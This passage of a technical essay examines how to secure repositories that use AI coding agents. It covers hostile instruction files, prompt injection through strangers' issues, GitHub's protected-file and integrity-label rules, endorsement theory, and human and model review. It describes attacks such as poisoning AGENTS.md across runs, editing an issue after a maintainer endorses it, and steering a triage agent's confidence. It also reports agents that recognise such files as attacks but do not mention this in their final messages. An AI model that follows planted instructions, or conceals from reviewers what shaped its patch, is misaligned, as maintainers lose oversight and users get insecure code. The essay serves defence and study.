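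Under the minimum rule, the integrity label on `AGENTS.md` would have dropped to none when the run that had read the issue wrote to it, and the privileged run's label would have dropped to none when it loaded the file. A project could then have withheld the extra privileges. The rule requires a label on the file in the workspace, because the privileged run may never open the issue.

Isolated jobs are simpler, and GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference* describes several settings that add protection. A workflow's author can deny the agent write access to chosen paths, or add a step immediately before the agent starts, which could restore the instruction files from the main branch. Another setting, `bare`, stops Copilot, Claude and an agent called Pi from loading instruction files automatically, so they also miss the project's genuine guidance. It is off by default, and with Codex and Gemini it only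 produces a warning.

### Whether a hostile instruction file makes code less secure

Meged's attacks stole secrets and ran commands. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested whether a hostile instruction file could also make an agent write vulnerable code. They call instruction files "project memory files". The tests used 36 tasks from the SecRepoBench benchmark, three for each of 12 classes of weakness. In each task, the agent fills in a missing part of a real C or C++ project.

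For each class, the researchers wrote a mild and a forceful hostile file. Both describe defensive checks as bad engineering and state that internal code should trust whatever its caller supplies. The forceful version adds pressure about performance and dismisses comments that ask for a check. Neither mentions security or names the task. Each agent attempted each task once without a file, once with the mild file and once with the forceful one.

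The agents were Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode running on either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Code counted as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input known to crash the vulnerable version, and as working if it passed the developers' tests.

The hostile files changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and the share rose in four of the six comparisons. Between 80 and 92 per cent of the code worked, with or without a file. The researchers also compared 204 pairs of results for the same task, one written with a file and one without. In 30 pairs only one result was secure, and in 15 of those 30 it was the one written with the file.

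The largest change was three tasks, and the researchers treat any change of fewer than six as indistinguishable from chance. A simple calculation gives the same threshold. If the file had no effect, each task whose outcome differed would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that all of them would go the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^5 \approx 6\% \text{ for five tasks}, \qquad 2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^6 \approx 3\% \text{ for six}.$$

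Only six tasks fall below the usual 5 per cent cut-off. With one attempt per task, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also had no harmless instruction file for comparison. On the other hand, the repositories contained no competing instructions, which favoured the attacker.

Hostile bug reports had a much stronger effect in the study by Trad and colleagues. A general rule against defensive checks may affect a model less than a request for a particular harmful change, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

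Santos de Moura and colleagues also checked whether the agents disclosed the file's influence. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it said it had left out checks because of an instruction in the file, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. With either model, OpenCode almost never named the file in its final messages, but it did so far more often in its recorded reasoning.

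In 18 sessions, the agent described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but it named the attack in its final message in only four of them. Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. Security was worse in three of the 18 sessions than on the same tasks without a file, and better in two. DeepSeek once called the file adversarial, decided to ignore it, and still wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file.

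A reviewer therefore can't rely on the final message to learn which instructions shaped a patch. The program around the agent loads the instruction file, so it can add the file's name, hash and integrity level to the inputs in the patch's attestation. If the project later finds a hostile line in the file, it can search for every patch the agent wrote with that line loaded.

The study gives little support for a strict rule based on code quality alone. The stronger reasons for one are that the build system follows manifests and workflow files exactly, and that in attacks such as Meged's, an instruction file affects what a privileged agent does.

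### GitHub's protected-file rule

GitHub Agentic Workflows checks the names and locations of the files in a patch before opening a pull request or pushing to one. GitHub protects these groups by default:

| Group | Examples | Matched by |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency manifests and lock files | `package.json`, `go.mod`, `pyproject.toml`, `uv.lock` | File name, in any folder |
| Agent instruction files | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `.codex/` | File or folder name |
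| Repository and tool settings | `.github/`, `.githooks/`, and any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot | Folder |
| Governance files | `CODEOWNERS`, `DESIGN.md` | File name, in any folder |
| Common documentation | `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md`, `SECURITY.md` | File name, at the top level |

The list includes documentation because agents often load it as context, so a sentence in a README can end up in later prompts. The rule for dot folders covers new tools without anyone having to update the list.

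The documentation is less clear about instruction files. According to one passage, `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` are protected in every workflow. According to another, the protected instruction files depend on the agent in use, and for Copilot the only one is `AGENTS.md`. If the second passage is correct, a Copilot workflow could change the `CLAUDE.md` that a Claude workflow later takes instructions from. The table of manifests also omits Rust's `Cargo.toml`, and `requirements-dev.txt` would not match the listed name `requirements.txt`.

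A workflow's author chooses what happens when a patch touches a protected file:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| `blocked` | The pull request or push fails with an error |
| `fallback-to-issue` | GitHub opens an issue with a warning, and a person decides whether to apply the changes |
| `allowed` | The patch continues to the other gates |

GitHub's documentation lists `blocked` as the default. A project that depends on refusal should still set `blocked` explicitly in its workflow, because defaults can change between versions. If a reusable workflow takes its policy from its caller, GitHub treats any unrecognised value as `blocked`.

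An author who wants the pull request to open and wait for a specialist can put a review rule on the branch and then choose `allowed`. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for changes to chosen files. Patterns can exempt particular files or folders. This policy keeps the change where reviewers normally work, but it depends on the branch rule already being in place when the author chooses `allowed`.

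The hard block stops the whole patch, including changes to ordinary files, and GitHub then cancels the run's remaining outputs, such as comments. The failure report includes the setting that would switch the policy to `fallback-to-issue`. This is convenient, but it encourages a maintainer to relax the rule in response to the patch it stopped.

If GitHub's usual automation account posts the issue created by `fallback-to-issue`, the integrity filter would presumably count the issue as approved, although it may contain instructions for applying a patch whose integrity level is none. A project should keep such issues away from agents that act on open issues.

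An author can also exempt individual files through an `exclude` list. One of GitHub's examples exempts `AGENTS.md` so that an agent can update its own instructions. This is reasonable if the workflow reads only merged material, but if it reads strangers' issues, the exemption again lets untrusted text get into the agent's instructions.

The protected-file check alone would not have stopped the two-run attack, because it examines a patch after the agent has exited, and the privileged run read `AGENTS.md` directly from the shared workspace.

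### Combining the path with the label

GitHub's rule depends only on file paths. It treats a manifest change that a maintainer requested the same as one prompted by a stranger's issue, and it doesn't protect ordinary source files even if the whole patch has the integrity label `none`.

A combined rule could set a required level for each file. If $F(y)$ is the set of files that patch $y$ changes and $R(f)$ is the level required for file $f$, the patch is tainted whenever

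$$I(y) < \max_{f \in F(y)} R(f).$$

Suppose protected files require the label `merged` and other files require `approved`. The table compares the path rule set to `blocked`, a label rule requiring `approved` for every file, and the combined rule.

| Patch | Path rule | Label rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's request, ordinary code | Usual gates | Ordinary review | Ordinary review |
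| Maintainer's request, manifest | Refused | Ordinary review | Review by someone who knows the dependencies |
| Stranger's issue, path check | Usual gates | Full review | Full review |
| Stranger's issue, manifest | Refused | Full review | Refused until a maintainer requests the change separately |

The clean manifest change still gets a special review because a high label doesn't rule out mistakes by the model. Language models often suggest packages that don't exist, and Madatha cites research on attackers who publish malicious packages under the invented names. The path rule also works when the label is missing or too high, because it depends only on the list of changed files.

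The archive-extraction project is written in Python, so its manifest might be `pyproject.toml`. The path rule rejects the patch because it changes the manifest. If the agent had changed only the path check and its test, the rule would have let the patch through to the other gates, even though the path check is what the outsider asked to loosen.

Under the combined rule, the project refuses the patch because changing the manifest requires `merged` integrity and the patch has `none`. The maintainer should find out whether the repair needs the new package. If it doesn't, a patch without the manifest change can go to full review. If it does, the maintainer can inspect the package and request the manifest change in a separate run that doesn't read the issue.

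GitHub can also remove the manifest automatically. Files that match a pattern under `excluded-files` never enter the patch, so the protected-file check doesn't apply to them. Reviewers would then get the path-check repair without the package it may depend on, and GitHub doesn't test such pull requests by default. Listing the removed files in the pull request would prevent confusion.

### Three hard cases

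An outsider may report that a package the project uses has a known vulnerability and recommend a newer version. An agent that reads the report and updates the manifest produces a patch labeled none, so both the path rule and the combined rule block a change that the project needs quickly. A maintainer can check the report against the package's own security notice, then start a new run with a request that names the package and version. Because the new run never reads the report, its patch can be clean.

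A project that wants more automation could let the outsider's report determine only which package to update. If the manifest lists 40 packages and the program always selects the latest release, the outsider can choose among 40 updates but can't introduce a new package. This restriction fails if an attacker has taken over one of the 40 packages and published a malicious release. Waiting a few days before accepting a release reduces that risk but also delays fixes. GitHub offers a minimum release age for the agent software that its compiler installs, and in strict mode an author can't set it to zero.

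A lock file records the exact version, and often a hash, of every installed package, including packages that other packages require. A package manager writes the file, and changing one line of the manifest can alter hundreds of lines in it. GitHub protects lock files, which is sensible because an attacker could hide one altered entry among the others, but a person can't realistically check them line by line.

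The project can leave the agent's lock file out of the patch and have a trusted job generate a new one after someone approves the manifest. GitHub's example pattern for `excluded-files`, `**/*.lock`, covers `yarn.lock` and `uv.lock` but misses `package-lock.json` and `go.sum`. Once the new file exists, a reviewer can read a short list of packages whose versions changed. The new file may differ from the agent's only because someone published a release in the meantime.

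The minimum rule doesn't help much with the new lock file, because the package manager reads data from a public registry where strangers can publish, so the strict label is always none. A project has to explicitly decide to accept the registry's data for packages on its approved manifest. The recorded hashes then ensure that later builds install the same files, but not that the files are harmless.

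The path rule does not cover configuration inside ordinary source code. For example, the file containing the path check might begin with a list of folders where the application may extract archives. Adding the server's top folder to that list would disable the protection without changing a protected file. The Python test setup file `conftest.py` poses a similar problem, because the testing tool pytest runs it automatically.

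A project can move important settings into a separate folder and require a named team to approve changes there. It can also limit which files a workflow may change. GitHub's `allowed-files` setting refuses any patch that touches a file outside a list of patterns, so a repair workflow could be limited to `src/**` and `tests/**`. Both measures miss a setting left in ordinary code because nobody recognised it as one. An integrity label does not depend on recognising the setting. The archive patch has integrity `none` wherever the setting is, so the whole file goes to full review.

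The label also covers comments in source code. An agent repairing the path check might write in a comment that future changes should keep the check permissive, and a later agent that opens the file could follow that advice. No list of protected paths can prevent this, because any source file can contain a comment.

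## Human review as the step that raises a label

When a maintainer merges an agent's patch, GitHub treats everything in it as merged, and later runs trust it. If the agent copied text from a stranger, that one decision raises the text from the lowest integrity level to the highest.

Strict integrity and the low-water mark both forbid raising a label, so a project can use either rule only if someone may make exceptions, called endorsements. An endorsed patch still contains the outsider's influence, but the project has decided to accept it.

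### What the theory requires

Researchers first worked out how to limit such exceptions for secrets. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the idea that attackers should have no control over an authorised release. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) illustrates it with a program that publishes a secret value if a flag is true. An attacker who can change the flag controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can replace the secret with a different one controls what it releases. If neither is possible, an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches it.

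The same two dangers exist when a project accepts code. A stranger may propose a change, directly or through an agent, but shouldn't decide whether the project accepts it or which version it accepts. If a stranger's hidden instruction gets an agent to approve a pull request, the stranger has decided whether the project accepts it. If the agent pushes another commit after a maintainer approves the pull request, the project may accept code that the maintainer never saw.

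*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) adds a condition called transparent endorsement. A program may endorse data only if the people who supplied it could have read it. The condition is needed because people can sometimes influence data they can't see. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob submit sealed bids to an auctioneer, and the program labels both bids so that neither bidder can read them alone. Bob can't see Alice's bid, but the rules let him submit "Alice's bid plus one", and he wins at the lowest possible price. The auctioneer wrongly endorses that bid as if Bob had chosen the number himself.

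In terms of lists of readers and writers, let $W(x)$ be the untrusted people who may have influenced data $x$, and $S(x)$ the people who may read it. Roughly, the endorsement is transparent if

$$W(x) \subseteq S(x).$$

Bob's bid fails because $W = \{\text{Bob}\}$ and $S$ is empty. The remedy is to label each bid so that its own bidder can read it. The rules then stop Bob from copying Alice's bid into his own, because the copy would let him read her bid.

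The archive-extraction patch passes this test because everything the agent read was public, so the outsider could read it too. The patch would fail if the agent could also read the company's private deployment files and the issue asked for the default extraction folder to match the one used in production. The agent would look up the folder and write its name into the patch, so the outsider would have determined a line of code containing information they couldn't read. A reviewer who compared the line with the production settings would find it correct, approve it, and publish the private folder name.

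Transparent endorsement concerns the people who supplied the text, so it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer can see the text. A project has to require that separately. The attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected were in text that an agent reads but a person viewing the rendered page does not see. A maintainer who approves an issue containing hidden text approves that text too.

Cecchetti and colleagues' language also rejects any program in which untrusted data could influence the decision to endorse. A stranger's issue could influence the decisions of an agent that has read it, so under this rule the agent may not endorse anything.

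Endorsements deserve this much attention because they can be the only points where an attacker can influence a program. In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) proved a version of this for a small programming language and checked the proof with a proof assistant. If a program passes their type checker, every attack on it is equivalent to one by a much weaker attacker, who can only supply a value where the program endorses one and read a value where the program declassifies one. Programmers can therefore focus their audits on those statements.

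A repository with coding agents is much less orderly than the language in the proof, since web pages and other unlabelled text can reach the model. Even in the proof, the weak attacker chooses the value that the program endorses, which in a repository is the patch. Perfect labels would show the project which patches to examine, but the reviewer would still have to notice that a patch is harmful.

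### Conditions for a valid approval

The theory and the need for a reviewer to see the text suggest four conditions that an approval should meet before it raises a label:

1. A person with authority over the content gives it, and can't raise the content above their own level.
2. It covers the exact content that the person saw.
3. It ends when the content changes.
4. No agent can give it or trigger it.

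The restriction on agents also follows from the minimum rule, because an approval from an agent that has read the outsider's issue is labelled none. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states the more general principle that an authorised person sets the security policy and outside content cannot expand an agent's permissions.

The outsider's issue can mislead a maintainer too, but somebody has to decide what the project trusts. GitHub describes its whole trust scale as based on maintainers' endorsements. The conditions ensure that a maintainer made the decision about this content, but not that the decision was good.

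### Approving one file when a run reads many

The simplest way to tie approval of a pull request to the exact content reviewed is to record the ID of the commit the reviewer saw. Any new push changes the commit ID, so the approval no longer matches and the gate can cancel it.

Other approvals cover less than the person giving them may assume. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies approvals for deployments, releases and commands. A reviewer might approve a workflow file that runs Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in other files. The system records a hash of the workflow file. If someone then edits one of the descriptions, the hash still matches, and the run creates resources that nobody approved.

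Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file that the approved run reads, and 296 of the 542 (54.6 per cent) left the approved file itself unchanged. These were ordinary commits, not attacks. One repository contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6 per cent. The repositories were chosen because their workflows depend on other files, so the figure doesn't describe repositories in general.

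In one of Hossen's demonstrations, the approved file was a program that decides whether a change may go ahead. A separate settings file set how many human approvals the program required for high-risk changes. Editing one line in that file reduced the number from 1 to 0, and the check on the approved program did not detect the edit.

Hossen recommends approving a whole commit and running exactly that commit wherever possible. An approval that has to last longer, such as permission for an agent to run the same deployment command each week, should cover every repository file that the run is configured to read. In the 20 repositories, such an approval would have needed renewal after about one commit in ten.

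An agent shouldn't draw up the list of files. Hossen had two coding agents do this, and in 3 of 62 usable runs the record left out files it should have covered. Two of those three records were for a Terraform deployment but included no Terraform files. Their hashes were correct for the files they did include, so nothing in them revealed the omission. The gate should compute the hash itself and take the list from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs.

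Even when the approval of a pull request covers a specific commit, other changes can make that commit unsafe before it is merged. Suppose a maintainer accepts the looser path check because the function that writes the files checks each path again. Before the merge, somebody else merges a cleanup that removes the second check. The approved commit is the same, but the merged program can now write outside the folder.

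Requiring a new approval whenever the main branch changes would prevent this, but on a branch with 20 merges a day, an approval would last little more than an hour on average. A rule that needs fewer repeat reviews would cancel an approval only when someone changes a file that the patch edits or that the edited code depends on. It would catch the removed check as long as the project's tools recorded the dependency.

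### Approval labels and emoji reactions

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an approval label endorses an issue or pull request, apparently no matter who adds it. Strangers can't normally add labels to a project's issues, but a bot or an agent may have permission to.

Emoji reactions identify the endorser better. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart raises an item to approved only if the account that added it is itself at approved or above. GitHub describes these accounts as owners, members and collaborators, but its reference documentation includes any account at the required level. Trusted bots are also at approved, so it is unclear whether a bot's thumbs-up would count. If a project changed the threshold to `unapproved`, a past contributor could presumably raise a stranger's issue above the contributor's own level.

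Neither method ties the endorsement to the text. GitHub documents no rule that removes a label or reaction after an edit, and the person who opened an issue can normally edit it. The outsider could report the extraction bug, wait for a thumbs-up, and then add the proposal to loosen the path check. A gate could prevent this by recording a hash of the issue's text when the maintainer endorses it and ignoring the endorsement if the hash changes.

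A reaction may also not be meant as an endorsement. People use a thumbs-up to agree that a bug is annoying, or a heart to thank someone for reporting it. A maintainer who turns the feature on should tell colleagues that reactions now determine what agents read, and could choose a rarely used emoji, such as the rocket, as the endorsement.

Endorsing an issue also affects the patch. In the archive example, suppose a maintainer gives the outsider's issue a thumbs-up to confirm that the bug is real. The issue rises to approved, and the patch's label becomes

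$$\min\{\text{merged}, \dots, \text{merged}, \text{approved}, \text{approved}\} = \text{approved}.$$

The patch is now labeled clean, so under the decision table it no longer needs a second approver, even though the agent read the same text as before and nobody has looked at the code. A maintainer who wants to confirm only the bug can open a new issue that describes the rejected file names and states that paths outside the folder must stay blocked. The agent can then work from that issue without reading the proposal.

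### Agents that can grant approval

A triage agent that is allowed to add labels can break all four conditions. It is not an authorised person, its label isn't tied to the text, the label survives an edit, and the agent has read the stranger's words. The project should therefore not use one label, such as `triaged`, both to sort issues and to endorse them, and it should leave endorsing labels off the list that agents may apply. Letting an agent add a refusal label is safer because that can only lower an issue's level, so the worst an attacker could do with it is hide genuine reports.

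Adding an approval step to the triage agent doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In July 2026 GitHub released controls that let an agent suggest changes to an issue, such as new labels, and wait for someone to accept them. GitHub called these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply the changes directly.

The agent also rates its own confidence. By default, GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the others for a person. A stranger's text can therefore determine whether anyone reviews the label by making the agent more confident. Robust declassification forbids this kind of control for secrets. Holding changes for review helps catch an honest agent's mistakes. To make the approval binding, the project would have to deny the agent permission to add the label and have a separate program add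 it after a person agrees.

| Method | Authorised person | Exact content | Ends after a change | Out of agents' reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval label | Not checked | No | No documented rule | Only if no agent may add it |
| Emoji reaction | Checked | No | No documented rule | Unclear for trusted bots |
| Label added by a triage agent | No | No | No documented rule | No |
| Maintainer approves a patch they requested | Yes | If tied to the commit | If a new push cancels it | If agents can't submit approvals |

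### Approving a patch one has requested

A maintainer who asks an agent for a patch and then approves it can meet all four conditions. However, the same person chose the task and judged the result, so the project has lost Clark and Wilson's separation of duty. Knowing the task helps the maintainer spot an unrelated change to the login code. But a maintainer who has already accepted the outsider's explanation of the bug may not question a fix based on it.

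People can also be poor judges of the security of code they wrote themselves. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote security-related code with or without GitHub Copilot. None of the solutions was fully secure, yet most participants were confident in theirs. On a task about encrypted connections, three people without Copilot and one with it admitted that their code was insecure. On a task about logging in through another service, five without it and two with it did. Copilot made no statistically significant difference, so the overconfidence can't be blamed on the assistant. The participants also wrote the code themselves, with or without Copilot, while a maintainer who delegates the whole task to an agent may know the result less well.

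For tainted patches, the project should require approval from someone who didn't request the work. That person should read the issue only after forming an opinion of the patch, so that the outsider's explanation doesn't influence their first judgment.

### How often reviewers notice a vulnerability

There appears to be no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often human reviewers notice vulnerabilities in patches written by agents. The value of an endorsement depends heavily on that number. Suppose a fraction $h$ of tainted patches is harmful, reviewers catch a fraction $d$ of those, and they never reject a harmless patch. The chance that an approved patch is harmful is then

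$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d) + (1-h)}.$$

If 2 per cent of the patches are harmful and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, about 0.4 per cent of approved patches are harmful. If reviewers catch only 30 per cent, the figure is 1.4 per cent, not far below the 2 per cent without review. In both cases GitHub gives the merged patch the same label.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the study closest in design to the missing one, analysed 36 people who oversaw an AI programming assistant while wearing gaze-tracking glasses. Some of the code was correct, some had a defect that failed the checks, and some had a silent defect that passed them. The silent defects resemble the hostile patches that passed the tests in Trad and colleagues' study. But the defects were general programming errors, and participants needed only basic Python skills, so the experiment is weak evidence about a maintainer looking for a planted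 vulnerability.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) compares its own work with earlier studies that measured different things. One, a brain-imaging experiment, examined whether 37 students accepted pull requests labelled as human or machine work and where they directed their attention during review. Another analysed 278,790 review conversations for the number of review rounds and the kind of feedback.

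Data from real projects suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI research repositories on GitHub from early 2024 to June 2026. Throughout that period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The rate fell below 30 per cent for accounts the study calls fleet operators, presumably people running many agents.

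Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Reviewers may have commented less because the code needed less correction, or because they discussed it elsewhere. The rate fell for both groups, which also suggests that AI authorship isn't the only cause. Still, human review can justify raising a label only if someone reviewed the code.

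*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that an agent's "silent" pull request was no more or less likely to be accepted if it changed the number of vulnerabilities in the project. However, 98.53 per cent of these pull requests caused no net change in that number, so there were few cases in which to detect an effect.

Older studies of mostly human-written code show that reviewers seldom discuss security. According to *SecureReviewer* (2025), Yu and colleagues found that security defects accounted for less than 1 per cent of 430,000 review comments. Most patches may have had no security defect to discuss, so this figure isn't a detection rate. *SeRe* (2026) summarises two findings that are more informative. Reviewers often flagged race conditions, in which the timing of two operations causes a fault, but often missed SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes a database command. Thompson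 and Wagner found that, across 3,126 open-source projects, thorough review went with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

That last result weakens the case for a second approver who only glances at the patch. It is a correlation across whole projects, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for the few patches that an outsider may have influenced. A project could ask the second approver to do a specific check that the first may not have done, such as trying paths that lead outside the folder.

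### Tests, scanners and a second model

A project can run automated checks on every patch, and fatigue doesn't affect them. Their main weakness as endorsers is that each one covers only part of what a reviewer should consider. Many of Trad and colleagues' hostile patches passed both the tests and the scanners. Combining several scanners catches more problems, but research cited in *SeRe* found that 76 per cent of the resulting warnings were irrelevant. Reviewers who see about three irrelevant warnings for every relevant one may start to ignore them all.

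A scanner also can't determine what the project intends. Loosening the path check is correct if it admits harmless names with two dots, but dangerous if it admits paths outside the folder. A test can distinguish these cases if a maintainer wrote it before the agent started and the agent can't change it. The test's result is good evidence about the behaviour it covers, and a maintainer should see that result before deciding.

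A second language model can examine a wider range of faults, but results have varied considerably. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's review feature often missed serious vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, and commented mainly on minor issues such as style and spelling. *CyberDual* (2026) tested newer models as reviewers against vulnerabilities that other models had planted during software maintenance. The reviewers caught well over four fifths of the working attacks, and one did markedly better when it ran the code instead of only reading it. The two studies used different tasks, so the difference in results can't be attributed to better models alone.

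When the two Claude models missed an attack, they usually approved the patch. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol more often rejected the patch but repaired the wrong part of the code, leaving the vulnerability in place. A gate that stopped every rejected patch would have caught many of those attacks, but a gate that merged the model's repair would have let them through.

A second model can't endorse a patch, however good its record, because the ban on approval by agents applies to it too. The project can still act on the model's rejection, because stopping a patch never raises its label. If a model, test or scanner flags a problem, the project stops the patch or reviews it for longer. A person still has to approve any patch that none of them flags.

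Adding a model to a human review may help less than the separate figures suggest. Suppose a person catches half of the harmful patches and a model catches 80 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 10\%.$$

If the person misses everything the model misses, together they still miss 20 per cent, and the person has added nothing. A persuasive bug report makes that overlap more likely, because the same explanation can mislead both. The person should therefore judge the patch before reading the model's verdict.

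*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts people among the weak points a secure design must allow for, since a user may approve a request without understanding it. Human error played a part in two of the eleven attacks it analyses. One way to allow for such errors is to ask people to approve less at a time. A maintainer can check what the new code accepts when approving a single change to the path check with the old test's result beside it, but will probably have to take most of the changes on trust when approving a hundred files.
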